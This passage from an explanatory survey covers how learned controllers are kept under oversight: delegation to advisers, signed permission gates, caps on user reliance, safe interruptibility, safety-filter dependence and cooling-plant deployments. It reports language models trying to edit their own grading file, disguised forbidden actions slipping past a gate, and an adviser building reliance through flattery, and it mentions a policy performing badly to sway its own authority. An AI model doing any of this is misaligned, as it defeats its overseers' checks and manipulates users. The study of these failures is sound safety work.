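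The method addresses irreversible mistakes. Suppose that in one environment, action A earns a reward of 1 at every step, while action B leads to a trap, a state where the reward is 0 forever. In a second environment, the effects of the two actions are swapped. A learner that does not know which environment it is in cannot find out safely, because a single wrong action traps it permanently. Most performance guarantees for reinforcement learning avoid this problem by assuming that there are no traps or that the learner can start again.

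Kosoy's learner starts with a finite list of hypotheses about how the environment works and how the adviser behaves. It then proceeds as follows:

1. At regular intervals, pick a hypothesis at random, according to its current probability, and plan the best actions under it.
2. Before each action, check whether the adviser might take that action in this state under every remaining hypothesis. If so, take it.
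3. Otherwise, delegate.
4. Update the probabilities from what happened and drop hypotheses that have become too unlikely.

In the example, one delegation settles the matter. If the adviser takes A, then A is safe.

#### The guarantee

The proof requires a "sane" adviser, who never takes an action that lowers the reward achievable in the long run, and who takes an optimal action with a probability above some minimum $p$ in every state. The regret is the gap between the learner's expected reward and the best possible one, on a scale from 0 to 1. For discount factors close enough to 1, it is at most

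$$C\left[N^6\ln N\left(\frac1p+m\right)(b+1)\,(1-\gamma)\right]^{1/4},$$

where $N$ is the number of hypotheses, $m$ the number of actions, $b$ a measure of how costly a recoverable mistake can be, and $C$ a constant. A learner with discount factor $\gamma$ plans about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps ahead, and the regret shrinks to zero as this horizon grows. The number of delegations grows only with the fourth root of the horizon, so a horizon 10,000 times longer requires about ten times as many.

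The bound is of little use at practical horizons. The regret can never exceed 1, and with ten hypotheses, two actions, $p = 0.1$ and the most favourable values $C = 1$ and $b = 0$, the bound falls below 1 only when the horizon exceeds 27 million steps.

Delegating every action would be safe but could waste most of the reward. Kosoy's earlier essay *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives an example with three actions, where one leads to a trap and the other two earn rewards of 0 and 1. An adviser who avoids the trap but chooses between the other two almost at random earns about half the possible reward. The learner sees that both are safe and eventually takes only the better one.

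#### Can the adviser avoid every catastrophe?

People do make catastrophic mistakes, and Kosoy (2017), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, calls the requirement that the adviser avoid them "unrealistic for humans in the real world". The requirement also rules out using the learner to prevent disasters that the adviser could not prevent alone.

One reply is that any method needs some prior knowledge. If an action is fatal in one possible environment and necessary in another, and the learner cannot tell beforehand which one it is in, no method can do well in both. The earlier essay therefore also considers advisers with uncertain beliefs about the environment. Under its assumptions, the learner then does as well as possible judged by those beliefs, which is a weaker guarantee because the beliefs may be wrong. Another way to weaken the requirement is to allow the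 adviser a small probability of causing lasting harm, which adds to the possible loss.

A second objection is that an adviser who acts sensibly alone may not do so after the learner has changed the situation. For example, an adviser who knows nothing about nuclear reactors could not safely take over halfway through building one, and a driver who has to take over in the middle of a skid faces the same difficulty. A written explanation of the plan might help, but only if the adviser has time to read it and can understand it.

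### Keeping the limit out of the learner's reach

Requests for human help protect the system only if the policy cannot change the rule that triggers them. Training reinforces behavior that raises the reward, so if the policy can widen the cap on its own authority and a wider cap allows higher rewards, training will tend to make it do so, even if no one intended it.

*Governed Individuation* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by separating proposals from permissions. An operator records the permitted effects in a fixed file, and a gate checks every proposed action against it. The learned parts can change which actions they propose, but they cannot modify the file, the gate or the operator's signatures. Each time the system starts, it computes a short code from the file so that anyone can check that the limits have not changed.

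The system may tighten the limits by itself, but any widening needs the operator's cryptographic signature. A change that removes one permission and adds another also counts as widening, because otherwise a learner could trade a useless permission for a dangerous one.

Qin and colleagues prove that

$$\Pr(\text{an executed action exceeds the limits}) \le \delta_A + \delta_{\text{impl}} + \delta_{\text{hash}}.$$

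The three terms are the probabilities that the gate misjudges an action's effect, that something bypasses the gate, and that someone replaces the file without changing its code. None of them depends on what the agent has learned. A badly trained agent may propose many forbidden actions and get little done, but the bound stays the same.

The tests used language models that repaired software. After repeated reports that a repair had failed, the models sometimes proposed editing the file that graded them. On the worst task for each of two models, this happened in all 12 runs. The gate blocked every such edit. Qin and colleagues also attacked the gate with 32 disguised forbidden actions. A version that checked only the actions' names and stated purposes let 75% through, while one that also traced which files the program opened blocked them all.

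Safety then depends on how well the gate can check effects. Qin and colleagues point out that no perfect check exists for arbitrary programs, and they did not test physical machines. For a controller with a numerical cap, the gate only has to compare $|u-u_b|$ with $\varepsilon$, which is easy. Checking that the plant stays in its recoverable set is harder and depends on a model of the plant.

Write protection also does not stop a policy from influencing the measurements used to set its authority. Under a rule like the Stability Alignment Gate's, for example, a policy could do this by performing badly. A signature does not protect against an operator who signs whatever the system recommends.

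### When a person follows the advice

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) argues that a learned policy that only gives advice has no authority through a single piece of advice, since a person decides whether to act on it, but can gain authority during a long relationship. For example, someone who uses an assistant for driving directions may stop checking them because they are usually right, and a year later be unable to find the way alone.

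In Oberman's model, the person's reliance $z_t$ is the probability of following the advice in round $t$. Otherwise, the person does what they would have done without it. Reliance works much like the learned policy's share of a command, except that the adviser's messages can change it:

$$z_{t+1} = (1-\delta)z_t + \eta(m_t)(1-z_t).$$

Here $\delta$ is the rate at which reliance fades, and $\eta(m_t)$ measures how strongly the message $m_t$ builds reliance, for example through flattery. The factor $1-z_t$ keeps reliance from exceeding 1.

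The adviser is rewarded for the person's approval, and people who rely on it more approve more readily. In each round, it can give the most helpful answer or a slightly less helpful one that builds reliance. The second option lowers approval by $c$ now and raises it by $\alpha$ per unit of added reliance in every later round.

#### Fifteen rounds or sixteen

Oberman's example uses $c = 0.1$, $\alpha = 1$, $\eta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.95$, with no fading. Building reliance in the first round costs 0.1 and raises approval by 0.01 in each later round. If the conversation ends after $\tau$ rounds, the discounted gain is

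$$0.01\left(0.95+0.95^2+\dots+0.95^{\tau-1}\right).$$

This is 0.097 for 15 rounds and 0.102 for 16. The adviser's best strategy is therefore to answer helpfully throughout a 15-round conversation but to build reliance in a 16-round one. One extra round can change how the same system behaves with the same reward, so a test with short conversations could miss the problem.

The change at 16 rounds is small. Building reliance is worthwhile only in the first round, which raises reliance to 1%. In an endless relationship, it is worthwhile for 64 rounds, until reliance reaches about 47%. These numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not measurements of real users. The model also leaves out people who use advice to form their own plan, such as a driver who sees a suggested detour, guesses there is traffic ahead, and picks a different route.

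#### Caps and memory resets

Oberman considers an external cap that keeps reliance below a fixed level whatever the adviser does, because a check at the start, when reliance is still zero, does not limit how far reliance can grow. The cap preserves part of what the person can achieve by their own choices, even with the worst possible advice. In the example, a cap of 10% guarantees the person, in each round, at least 90% of the value of acting alone.

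The cap does not undo harm that has already happened. If following one bad message leads to an irreversible state, a reliance of 10% gives a 10% chance of reaching that state in each round with a bad message, and an 88% chance of reaching it within 20 such rounds. The adviser also still has a reason to build reliance up to the cap.

A memory reset instead changes the adviser's incentive to build reliance. In the example, if reliance returns to zero after every 15 rounds, building it is never worthwhile for the adviser. But the person's habits may persist after the adviser's memory is cleared, and someone who starts a new conversation with a lot of trust is exposed to harm from the first round. A reset also does not reverse earlier harm.

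Neither measure restores skills that the person has lost through lack of practice. Oberman leaves this loss out of the model, but it matters in any system that relies on a human override. As operators lose skill, they can rescue the machine from fewer states, so a switching rule based on their earlier skill may hand them control too late.

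## What a policy learns when its actions are limited

An override during training changes the data the policy learns from. The policy proposes one command, the machine executes another, and the training program has to store one of them with the reward that followed. Depending on which command it stores, the policy may learn to avoid overrides, ignore them or rely on them.

### Recording an override

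Suppose a delivery robot earns 10 for driving through a corridor at full speed and 4 for driving through it slowly. The policy proposes full speed, but a supervisor makes the robot drive slowly, so it earns 4. The program can record this in three ways:

- the proposed action: full speed earned 4
- the proposed action with a penalty of 1 for the override: full speed earned 3
- the executed action: slow driving earned 4

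A record of the proposed action and its outcome is accurate only while the supervisor is present. Recording the executed action instead keeps the data accurate when the supervisor is removed, but provides no information about how the system behaves at full speed.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends training the critic on the executed action, because otherwise the critic attributes outcomes to actions the machine never carried out. This is correct if the critic is meant to model the machine alone. If the override mechanism is permanent, training the critic on the policy's proposed actions is also correct, because the critic then models the machine and the mechanism together.

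Recording executed actions causes problems for algorithms such as PPO, which make each recorded action more or less probable depending on how well it turned out. This calculation assumes that the policy chose those actions. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) describes a related problem. When a fallback replaces a command completely, the executed command no longer depends on the policy, so the outcome gives little indication of how to change the policy to prevent another override. The paper recommends a gradual transition, in which the policy shifts towards safe behaviour and explores less as the safety margin shrinks.

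### Interruptions that leave learning unchanged

Sometimes the designer does not want overrides to affect what the policy learns. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. On half of its trips outside, it rains and a person has to shut the robot down and bring it in, so it earns nothing. If training treats these interruptions as part of the task, the expected reward for carrying falls to 0.5, and the robot learns to stay inside even though the designer considers carrying more important.

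Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change of policy instead of a feature of the environment. In state $s$, the robot follows

$$\theta_t I(s)\,\pi_{\text{int}}(a|s) + \big(1-\theta_t I(s)\big)\,\pi(a|s),$$

where $\pi$ is its own policy and $\pi_{\text{int}}$ is the behaviour during an interruption, such as stopping. $I(s)$ gives the probability of an interruption in that state, and $\theta_t$ is the probability that the interruption takes effect. An algorithm is safely interruptible if $\pi$ still converges to the behaviour that would be optimal if no interruption ever happened again. Orseau and Armstrong prove this for Q-learning, an algorithm that always picks the action with the highest estimated value, apart from some random exploration. The similar algorithm Sarsa lacks the property but gains it with a simple change.

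The proof requires the robot to keep trying every action in every state, so $\theta_t$ must start below 1 and approach it slowly, for example as $1 - c/\ln t$ with $c$ between 0 and 1. With $c = 1$, 7% of interruptions would still have no effect after a million steps. That may be acceptable for a robot in the rain, but not for one at the edge of a cliff. The guarantee does not apply to a filter that always blocks a command.

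### Modified-action decision processes

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extend this analysis from interruptions to any change between the proposed and the executed action. The standard model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and a discount factor. Langlois and Everitt add a function

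$$P_A(a\,|\,\pi,s),$$

which is the probability that the machine executes action $a$ in state $s$ when its policy is $\pi$. Without modification, this is simply $\pi(a|s)$. Caps, shares, filters, human overrides and damaged actuators all fit this form.

To see how algorithms differ, suppose the delivery robot first chooses between the corridor and a detour worth 6. The choice itself earns no reward, and rewards are not discounted. In the corridor, the supervisor replaces full speed with slow driving on all but a tiny fraction of runs. Those few runs are enough for the algorithm to learn that full speed is worth 10.

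Q-learning values the corridor by the best action available there, which gives $\max(10,4) = 10$, so it chooses the corridor and earns 4. Sarsa uses the next action instead of the best one, but when someone modifies actions, "the next action" can mean either the action the robot executed or one drawn from the policy. Empirical Sarsa uses the executed action, so it values the corridor at 4 and takes the detour. Virtual Sarsa uses the action drawn from the policy, so it values the corridor at 10 and behaves like Q-learning.

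The result for empirical Sarsa depends on the override coming after the choice of route. The algorithm takes account of overrides at later steps but not at the current one, so if it does end up in the corridor, it still proposes full speed. Changing the record changes the outcome again:

| Algorithm and recorded action | Value of the corridor | Route chosen | Proposal in the corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
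| Q-learning, executed | 10 | Corridor | Full speed |
| Virtual Sarsa, executed | 10 | Corridor | Full speed |
| Empirical Sarsa, executed | 4 | Detour | Full speed |
| Q-learning, proposed | 4 | Detour | Either |
| Q-learning, proposed, penalty of 1 | 4 | Detour | Slow |

When the program records proposals, the override becomes part of the environment, and even Q-learning responds to it.

Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa, when trained on executed actions, converge to the policy that would be optimal if no actions were overridden. These two update rules therefore give the policy no incentive to avoid overrides. Empirical Sarsa creates an incentive to steer towards states with fewer overrides, but not to avoid an override in the current state by proposing a different action. Methods that search directly for the policy with the highest total reward, such as evolution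 strategies, create both incentives.

Virtual Sarsa ignores overrides even though it is on-policy, meaning that it evaluates the policy it is following. The distinction between on-policy algorithms and off-policy ones such as Q-learning, which can learn about a different policy, therefore does not explain which algorithms ignore overrides, as earlier researchers had suspected it did. The proofs cover algorithms that store a separate value for every state and action, and they require the machine to execute every action in every state repeatedly. Neural networks that learn behind a strict filter meet neither condition. In some environments, empirical Sarsa also has nothing to converge to, because no policy satisfies its equations.

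#### The cost of indifference

In the example, the robot loses 2 points by ignoring the override, since it earns 4 in the corridor and could have earned 6. The loss can be more serious when the modification is damage the robot does to itself. Langlois and Everitt tested this in a small grid world with a bottle of whisky on the way to the goal. Drinking it earns a small reward but makes many of the later moves random, so the goal is harder to reach. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa learned to drink the whisky, while empirical Sarsa and an evolution strategy learned to avoid it. In a separate test with a supervisor, the two algorithms that drank the whisky were the only ones that did not act to prevent interruptions.

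Designers can get both advantages by recording the executed action after an interruption and the proposed action after self-inflicted damage. An algorithm such as Q-learning then ignores the interruptions but learns to avoid the damage. This works only if the change to the action depends on the current state and proposed action, not on the policy as a whole.

### Dependence in 880 trained agents

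A policy should usually learn from a safety filter's overrides, but recording its proposals is not enough to make it do so. In the corridor, full speed and slow driving both earn 4 when there is no penalty, so training does not favour slow driving, even though only slow driving is safe without the filter. The policy may then perform well until someone removes the filter, and the resulting loss of safe or successful behaviour is called dependence.

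Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 agents to find out how often dependence occurs. They used 88 set-ups with ten random seeds each, and compared five training configurations:

1. no runtime assurance
2. no assurance, but a penalty for breaking a safety limit
3. assurance, with the proposed action recorded
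4. assurance, with the proposed action recorded and a penalty for each intervention
5. assurance, with the executed action recorded

Hamilton and colleagues used four assurance methods. Each checked commands either against a predefined safe set or by simulating the fallback controller, and intervened either by replacing the command entirely or by making the smallest safe change. They trained agents with on-policy PPO and off-policy SAC, then tested each finished agent 100 times with the assurance on and 100 times with it off.

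The main task was docking a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. It starts 100 to 150 metres from its target and has to come within 20 metres at less than 0.2 metres per second. On the way, the assurance enforces a speed limit that rises with distance and is about 0.4 metres per second at 100 metres. The table gives the results for PPO in two dimensions:

| Assurance method in training | Penalty | Success, assurance on | Success, assurance off | Violations per run, assurance off |
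|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching, set defined in advance | No | 0.85 | 0.83 | 155 |
| | Yes | 0.88 | 0.89 | 1 |
| Switching, simulated fallback | No | 0.92 | 0.34 | 148 |
| | Yes | 0.73 | 0.46 | 148 |
| Smallest change, set defined in advance | No | 0.96 | 0.23 | 127 |
| | Yes | 0.93 | 0.80 | 153 |
| Smallest change, simulated fallback | No | 0.96 | 0.19 | 115 |
| | Yes | 0.95 | 0.77 | 156 |

Without a penalty, three of the four methods made agents depend heavily on the assurance. With the smallest-change methods, agents docked in about 330 steps, and the assurance corrected their actions in almost 290 of them. Agents trained without assurance but with a penalty for violations typically took more than twice as long. The dependent agents had apparently learned to approach too fast and rely on the assurance to keep them within the speed limit.

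Switching with a set defined in advance is the exception, since success at docking hardly changed when Hamilton and colleagues turned the assurance off. But without it, the agents broke the limit 155 times in an average run of 230 steps. With a penalty, the same method produced agents that docked successfully with almost no violations. The penalty also restored most of the success lost with the smallest-change methods, but it did not reduce their violations.

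#### Cases without dependence

In three dimensions, agents trained with a penalty succeeded about as often with assurance as without it under three of the four methods (0.94 and 0.93, 0.89 and 0.89, and 0.89 and 0.92). The fourth method, smallest change with a simulated fallback, intervened at almost every step and prevented docking almost entirely. Even agents that had trained without it docked in only 3% of runs when it was on, compared with 80% when it was off.

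PPO agents also showed no dependence on assurance when they learned to balance a pendulum with their proposed actions recorded. They succeeded in every run with or without assurance, whether or not training had included a penalty. The reward in this task is highest when the pendulum is upright, far from the safety limit, so a good policy has little need to approach it.

Recording the executed action mostly made PPO agents learn poorly. In docking, they succeeded in at most 3% of runs. On the pendulum, they scored 851 out of 1,000 with assurance and 307 without. Hamilton and colleagues suggest that constant interventions near the limit kept the agents from exploring alternatives. PPO also assumes that the policy chose the recorded actions. This probably contributed, because SAC, which does not make this assumption, scored 985 on the pendulum both with and without assurance.

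#### How far the results generalise

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that dependence is always a risk but does not always occur, even among agents that differ only in their random seed. For each of the four assurance methods, they also trained a separate group of agents with a penalty for violations and no assurance. These four groups should differ only by chance, yet their success without assurance in two-dimensional docking ranged from 0.68 to 0.93. A drop from 0.92 to 0.34 is much larger than this range, but smaller differences between methods may be due to chance.

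They also report that dependence was more common with PPO than with SAC. The evidence for this is weak, because SAC was run with settings that the designers of the tasks had chosen for PPO, and it rarely learned to dock. Overall, they found that training was most effective without assurance but with a penalty for violations. If training itself must be safe, they recommend assurance with a penalty for interventions.

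### How large the penalty should be

In the corridor, any penalty above zero makes slow driving the better proposal, because the two proposals otherwise earn the same reward. A larger penalty is necessary when interventions help the policy earn more. In the docking task, each intervention subtracted 0.001 from the reward, and a successful docking earned 1. Agents trained with a penalty and a simulated fallback triggered about 108 interventions per run, so the penalties totaled only about 0.11. This may be why the penalty did so little there, although Hamilton and colleagues left the effect of its size to future work.

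*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) varied the penalty for a simulated running robot. Larger penalties made the policy safe earlier in training and safer when finished, but they lowered its return. With one of the two intervention rules, any penalty above zero was sufficient.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) shows that increasing the penalty weight can eventually lead to more interventions. In one comparison, the average number of interventions fell from 170 without a penalty to 1.0 at a weight of 0.1 and 0.5 at a weight of 0.5. It then rose to 51 at a weight of 1 and 39 at a weight of 2, with large differences between runs. The average return improved from −177 to −25 at a weight of 0.5, then fell to −156 at a weight of 2.

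The penalty can also depend on the size of the correction. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) distinguishes constant penalties, penalties proportional to the correction, and penalties designed for a particular filter. A constant penalty is the same whether a proposal was almost safe or far from safe. A proportional penalty is lower when the proposal is closer to safe, so it gives the policy a direction in which to improve.

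In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) tested five algorithms on a pendulum and a quadrotor. They too found that a penalty improved training. On average, replacing unsafe actions outright worked better than moving them to the nearest safe action. Hamilton and colleagues likewise found that agents learn best with complete switching. Their explanation is that switching lets the agent explore freely until the last moment, while small corrections begin earlier and narrow its range of experience.

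### When the filter stays on

A policy's dependence on its filter matters much less if the filter stays on. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that a policy can train behind a perfect filter, without any penalty, and lose no performance in the long run, as long as the same filter remains in place afterwards.

The theorem concerns the largest set of states from which some controller can keep the machine safe forever. A perfect filter $\phi$ has two properties in this set. The command it executes, $\phi(s,a)$, always keeps the machine in the set, and $\phi(s,a) = a$ whenever the proposal $a$ would do so by itself. The policy then learns in a filtered environment with reward

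$$r_\phi(s,a) = r\big(s,\phi(s,a)\big)$$

and with the next state also determined by $\phi(s,a)$. In the terms used earlier, the program records the proposed action.

The main idea of the proof is short. The filter leaves every safe proposal unchanged, so the best safe policy earns exactly as much with the filter as without it. Training behind the filter can therefore reach at least that level. It also cannot exceed it, because every command that the filter lets through is safe, so the policy and filter together amount to a safe policy. The best achievable results are equal:

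$$\max_{\pi} V_{\text{filtered}}^{\pi}(s) = \max_{\pi\ \text{safe}} V^{\pi}(s).$$

An algorithm that normally converges also converges in the filtered environment, since the filter is just a fixed part of that environment.

The theorem requires that training always starts in the safe set, that the rewards are bounded, and that the machine, the rewards and the filter do not change over time. The filter must also be the least restrictive one possible. If driving through the corridor at half speed were safe and earned 7, but the filter allowed only slow driving, no amount of training could raise the reward above 4. The theorem does not cover how long training takes.

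Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car that either had to reach a goal between pillars or follow a circle inside a wall, training each method with five random seeds. One filter simulated the fallback controller before each action and allowed the action only if the car could still stop safely. It prevented all safety violations in both tasks. A second filter relied on a neural network's estimate of safety and allowed some violations, but fewer than either of two common unfiltered methods. The filtered policies earned as much reward as the unfiltered ones, and in the circle task the policy trained with the simulating filter earned more. Both filters used learned fallback controllers that only approximate the best possible one, so the experiments support the theorem but don't fully meet its assumptions.

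### Why the theorem allows dependence

The theorem applies when the filter stays on after training, while the test for dependence is done with the filter removed, so the two results are compatible. A filter can turn many different proposals into the same executed command. These proposals have the same value in the filtered environment, but some would be dangerous without the filter. The theorem guarantees that the policy and filter together can reach the optimum, but it doesn't cover what the policy would do alone.

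The docking results fit this explanation, although the assurance methods were imperfect filters. With assurance on and no penalty, the three dependent groups docked in 92% to 96% of runs, about as often as the best group trained without assurance. With assurance off, the same agents docked in 19% to 34% of runs.

If the filter will stay on, a penalty is therefore not necessary for performance. A test with the filter off is still useful because it shows what the machine would do if the filter failed. Engineers who plan to remove the filter need to run that test first, and it should count violations as well as successes.

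### Learned and imperfect filters

For complex machines, nobody can compute a perfect filter, so recent work trains the filter too. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, use a critic $Q_h(s,a)$ that predicts the worst violation that will follow an action, with values above zero meaning harm. A second network corrects each proposal $a$ to an executed action $a'$. Training minimises

$$\|a'-a\|^2 + \lambda\,\max\big(0,\;Q_h(s,a')+\delta\big),$$

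where $\delta$ is a safety margin and $\lambda$ sets the weight of safety against staying close to the proposal. If no safe action exists, the same formula favours the least harmful one. The policy trains through this filter on the task reward alone.

In a simulation, a humanoid robot with 29 joints had to walk without entering protected areas. With the filter, it stayed out of them in 99.95% of 4,096 runs (all but about two), compared with 80% for a policy trained without any safety measures. The filtered robot still earned 97% of that policy's return. Tests on a real humanoid were demonstrations without statistics.

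Zhang and colleagues also measured the benefit of training the policy through the filter. In a circle task for a simulated car, the average return was 19.2 with this training and 9.0 when the filter was added only after training. Safety fell from 100% to 98.4%. Adding a filter only at deployment can therefore hurt performance, because the policy has never learned to do its task within the filter's limits.

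A learned filter also has to be strict enough. In a simple task where the highest rewards lay outside the safe region, halving the maximum $\lambda$ lowered the share of safe runs only from 100% to 99.99%, but reducing it to a quarter of its original value lowered the share to 0.01%. The return rose with this weaker filter because the policy learned to collect rewards that the filter failed to block. Zhang and colleagues apply the theorem of Oh and colleagues to an ideal version of their filter, but they state that the learned version has no formal guarantee.

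*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) also uses the same learned filter in training and deployment, for robots that play a touchdown game. The filter searches for a safe action close to the one the policy proposes and uses a fallback policy if it finds none. Because training includes the consequences of each override, the policy learns strategies that avoid unnecessary overrides.

#### Training with an unreliable fallback

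A policy can also learn to avoid overrides when the fallback itself is unsound. In *Learning When to Act*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) trained policies that choose a command and how long to hold it before the next update. If a prediction indicates danger, an LQR takes over and uses the shortest holding time. Each override carries a 100-point penalty.

On a simulated quadrotor with 12 state variables, this fallback was unstable in the linear model, where deviations could eventually grow by 19% per update. The trained policy still triggered no overrides, even when Haroon and colleagues raised or lowered the aircraft's mass by 30% or disturbed its thrust. It held each command for an average of 0.302 seconds, close to the maximum of 0.32.

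The thrust disturbances were a mild test, because they mainly affect altitude, while the override responds to tilt. A policy trained with an adjustable penalty in place of the overrides did about as well on this aircraft, so the fallback may have contributed little. Haroon and colleagues report no overrides under the tested conditions but do not guarantee the same elsewhere. In other conditions, the policy might need the fallback, and the fallback could make the situation worse.

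Haroon and colleagues' results also conflict with Hamilton and colleagues' finding that PPO benefits more from training with assurance than SAC does. On a pendulum, PPO either settled on the shortest holding time or kept triggering overrides, while SAC and another off-policy algorithm learned well. Haroon and colleagues attribute this to the penalties being rare but large, since algorithms that reuse stored data can learn from such penalties more easily. The better type of algorithm for training with overrides therefore seems to depend on the task and the penalties.

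## Results from cooling plants and aircraft

Operators have run learned controllers under several of these limits at once, on cooling plants in daily use and on a modified fighter aircraft. Energy savings and completed manoeuvres show that a controller and its limits worked well together, but not that the limits prevented harm, because a controller that never outputs a dangerous command does just as well without them. Judging the limits themselves requires a record of the commands they blocked and some way of knowing what those commands would have done.

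### Google's data centres

In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended settings for cooling data centres. Operators checked each recommendation and carried it out by hand. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the operators learned some better practices from the system, such as spreading the cooling load over more equipment, but found the work too laborious. In August 2018, Google announced that a new version was controlling the cooling directly, under the operators' supervision.

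The new version repeats the same cycle every five minutes:

1. Thousands of sensors provide a snapshot of the cooling system.
2. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature.
3. The program removes actions in which it has low confidence.
4. From the rest, it selects the actions with the lowest predicted energy use that satisfy a list of safety constraints written by the operators.
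5. The data centre's own control system checks these actions against a second set of constraints and carries them out.

If the plant violates a safety constraint under AI control, the system automatically switches to a neutral state. Operators can also end AI control at any time, which gradually returns the plant to its conventional rules.

The improvement in cooling efficiency over the plants' past performance rose from 12% to about 30% in nine months. Gasparik, Gamble and Gao (2018) give the same figures on Google's own blog. The percentages refer to the energy used per unit of cooling, so the saving on a data centre's whole electricity bill is much smaller. Google kept the system within a narrow operating range, giving up some savings for safety, and planned to widen the range later.

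Gamble and Gao attribute the rise to training data, which grew from about 12 million examples to more than 80 million. But their graph shows a trailing twelve-month figure. If the first twelve-month window covered the period before direct control, a constant 36% improvement from the first day of direct control would also have raised the figure from 12% to 30% in nine months, without any further learning. Because the saving is measured against past performance, changes in weather, servers or equipment could account for part of it.

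One decision every five minutes adds up to about 105,000 a year. Gamble and Gao don't report how many proposals the checks rejected, how often the operators ended AI control, or whether anything went wrong, so the checks may have prevented serious trouble or may have been rarely needed.

### Trials in commercial buildings

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count Google's data-centre system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because no public primary source distinguishes it from predictive control. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) give the closest thing to a technical description in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, which covers their use of a similar algorithm in commercial buildings. They worked with Trane, a supplier of building controls, to test the algorithm on two chiller plants, which produce cold water for air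 conditioning. One plant served several buildings on a university campus, and the other served a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic.

The baseline was Trane's rule-based controller, which selects which machines run and sets their target temperatures and flow rates. The learned system proposed new values for these settings every five minutes, and the machines' existing controllers followed them.

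For each decision, the program generated about 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfied 59 constraints on the settings themselves. Ten networks then predicted the energy use of each combination and its effect on 24 measurements with limits of their own, such as water temperatures. For an upper limit $c$, a combination stayed in the running only if

$$\mu + \sigma \le c,$$

where $\mu$ is the networks' average prediction and $\sigma$ their disagreement. With a limit of 45°F, an average of 44.4 with a spread of 0.4 passes. An average of 44.2 with a spread of 1 fails, although the expected temperature is lower.

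The program usually chose the remaining combination with the lowest sum of predicted energy use and ensemble disagreement. In 5% of decisions, it explored by counting disagreement in a combination's favour. This collected data where the energy predictions were uncertain, but only among combinations that had passed the constraint check. The building's control system ran further safety checks and could still change the command.

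Luo and colleagues used hand-written rules instead of the networks to set the number of running chillers, because chillers were allowed to switch on or off at most once every two hours and the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead.

#### Savings against a concurrent baseline

Each trial lasted three months, with the learned system and Trane's controller alternating daily. Luo and colleagues discarded the first two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The learned system used about 9% less energy than Trane's controller on the campus and 13% less in the commercial complex. Engineers had tuned Trane's controller beforehand, so the savings over a typical plant might be larger.

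This is much better evidence than a comparison with past performance, although it covers only two plants and part of the year. Savings were larger in cool weather and at low loads. On hot days with high loads, the equipment ran close to capacity, which left fewer options. Savings also grew during the trial, which Luo and colleagues suggest may be due to more data, software fixes and cooler autumn weather. These could also explain the rise that Google reported.

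#### How the constraints worked in practice

The learned system stayed within the 24 measurement limits about as often as Trane's controller. Both sometimes broke them, partly because some limits were too tight, and the team relaxed several during the trial. In some cases, the constraints contradicted each other and left no permitted action. In others, Trane's controller took actions that the learned system's constraints prohibited, and the plant still ran normally.

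If no action remained, or a violation exceeded a set tolerance, control returned automatically to Trane's rules. Staff at either company could also end AI control if a recommendation made them uneasy, and Trane then had to flip a switch to restore it. Luo and colleagues say the system was sometimes "kicked out" but not how often. They also had no time to test it with individual safeguards removed. The trial therefore shows that the whole system kept to its limits about as well as the conventional controller, but not how much the constraint filter contributed.

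One source of error would have been hard to detect from ensemble disagreement. Trane's rules had kept many settings constant for months, so networks trained on that record learned to predict from the state of the plant alone. Their predictions fitted the record well but were useless for choosing between actions. Luo and colleagues found the problem by changing one setting at a time, for example by half a degree, and comparing the predicted effect with what engineers expected. Scores on a large set of these tests became the main criterion for letting a new version control the plant. The team also stopped training on the conventional controller's data, although they had about ten times as much of it.

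The learned system compensated for a faulty sensor. The water had to be no warmer than 45°F at a shared sensor, but a chiller's own sensor read two degrees higher, so setting the chiller to 45°F produced water at 43°F. The learned system set it to 47°F, which saved energy and met the limit. If the shared sensor had instead read two degrees too low, the same behaviour would have produced water at 47°F while every check passed.

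### Cooling results since 2022

Later projects have mostly avoided learning by trial and error on the plant. In *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024), Meta explains that it trained a policy for airflow settings in a simulator because online learning risked overheating and service failures. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy that was trained on existing records and then controlled air-cooling units in a working data centre. The paper reports energy savings of 14–21% over 2,000 hours of experiments, with no violations of safety or operating constraints.

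That is a good result, but 2,000 hours is less than three months. Even if every hour were an independent trial, seeing no violations in that time would be consistent with violations in about 13 hours per year. The result also doesn't show whether the policy ever needed restraining.

Figures from vendors are harder to assess. The Datatech Times' *Schneider Electric* (2026), drafted from a company announcement, reports savings of "up to 22%" for AI control of heating, ventilation and air conditioning, but a maximum gives little indication of what a typical building saves. Telecompaper's *NTT Data, Daikin begin AI cooling optimisation trial for data centres* reports that the two companies planned to start the trial in July 2026 and hope to sell the resulting system. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) concludes that the algorithms have advanced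 faster than the evidence from deployment.

### Learned agents on the X-62A

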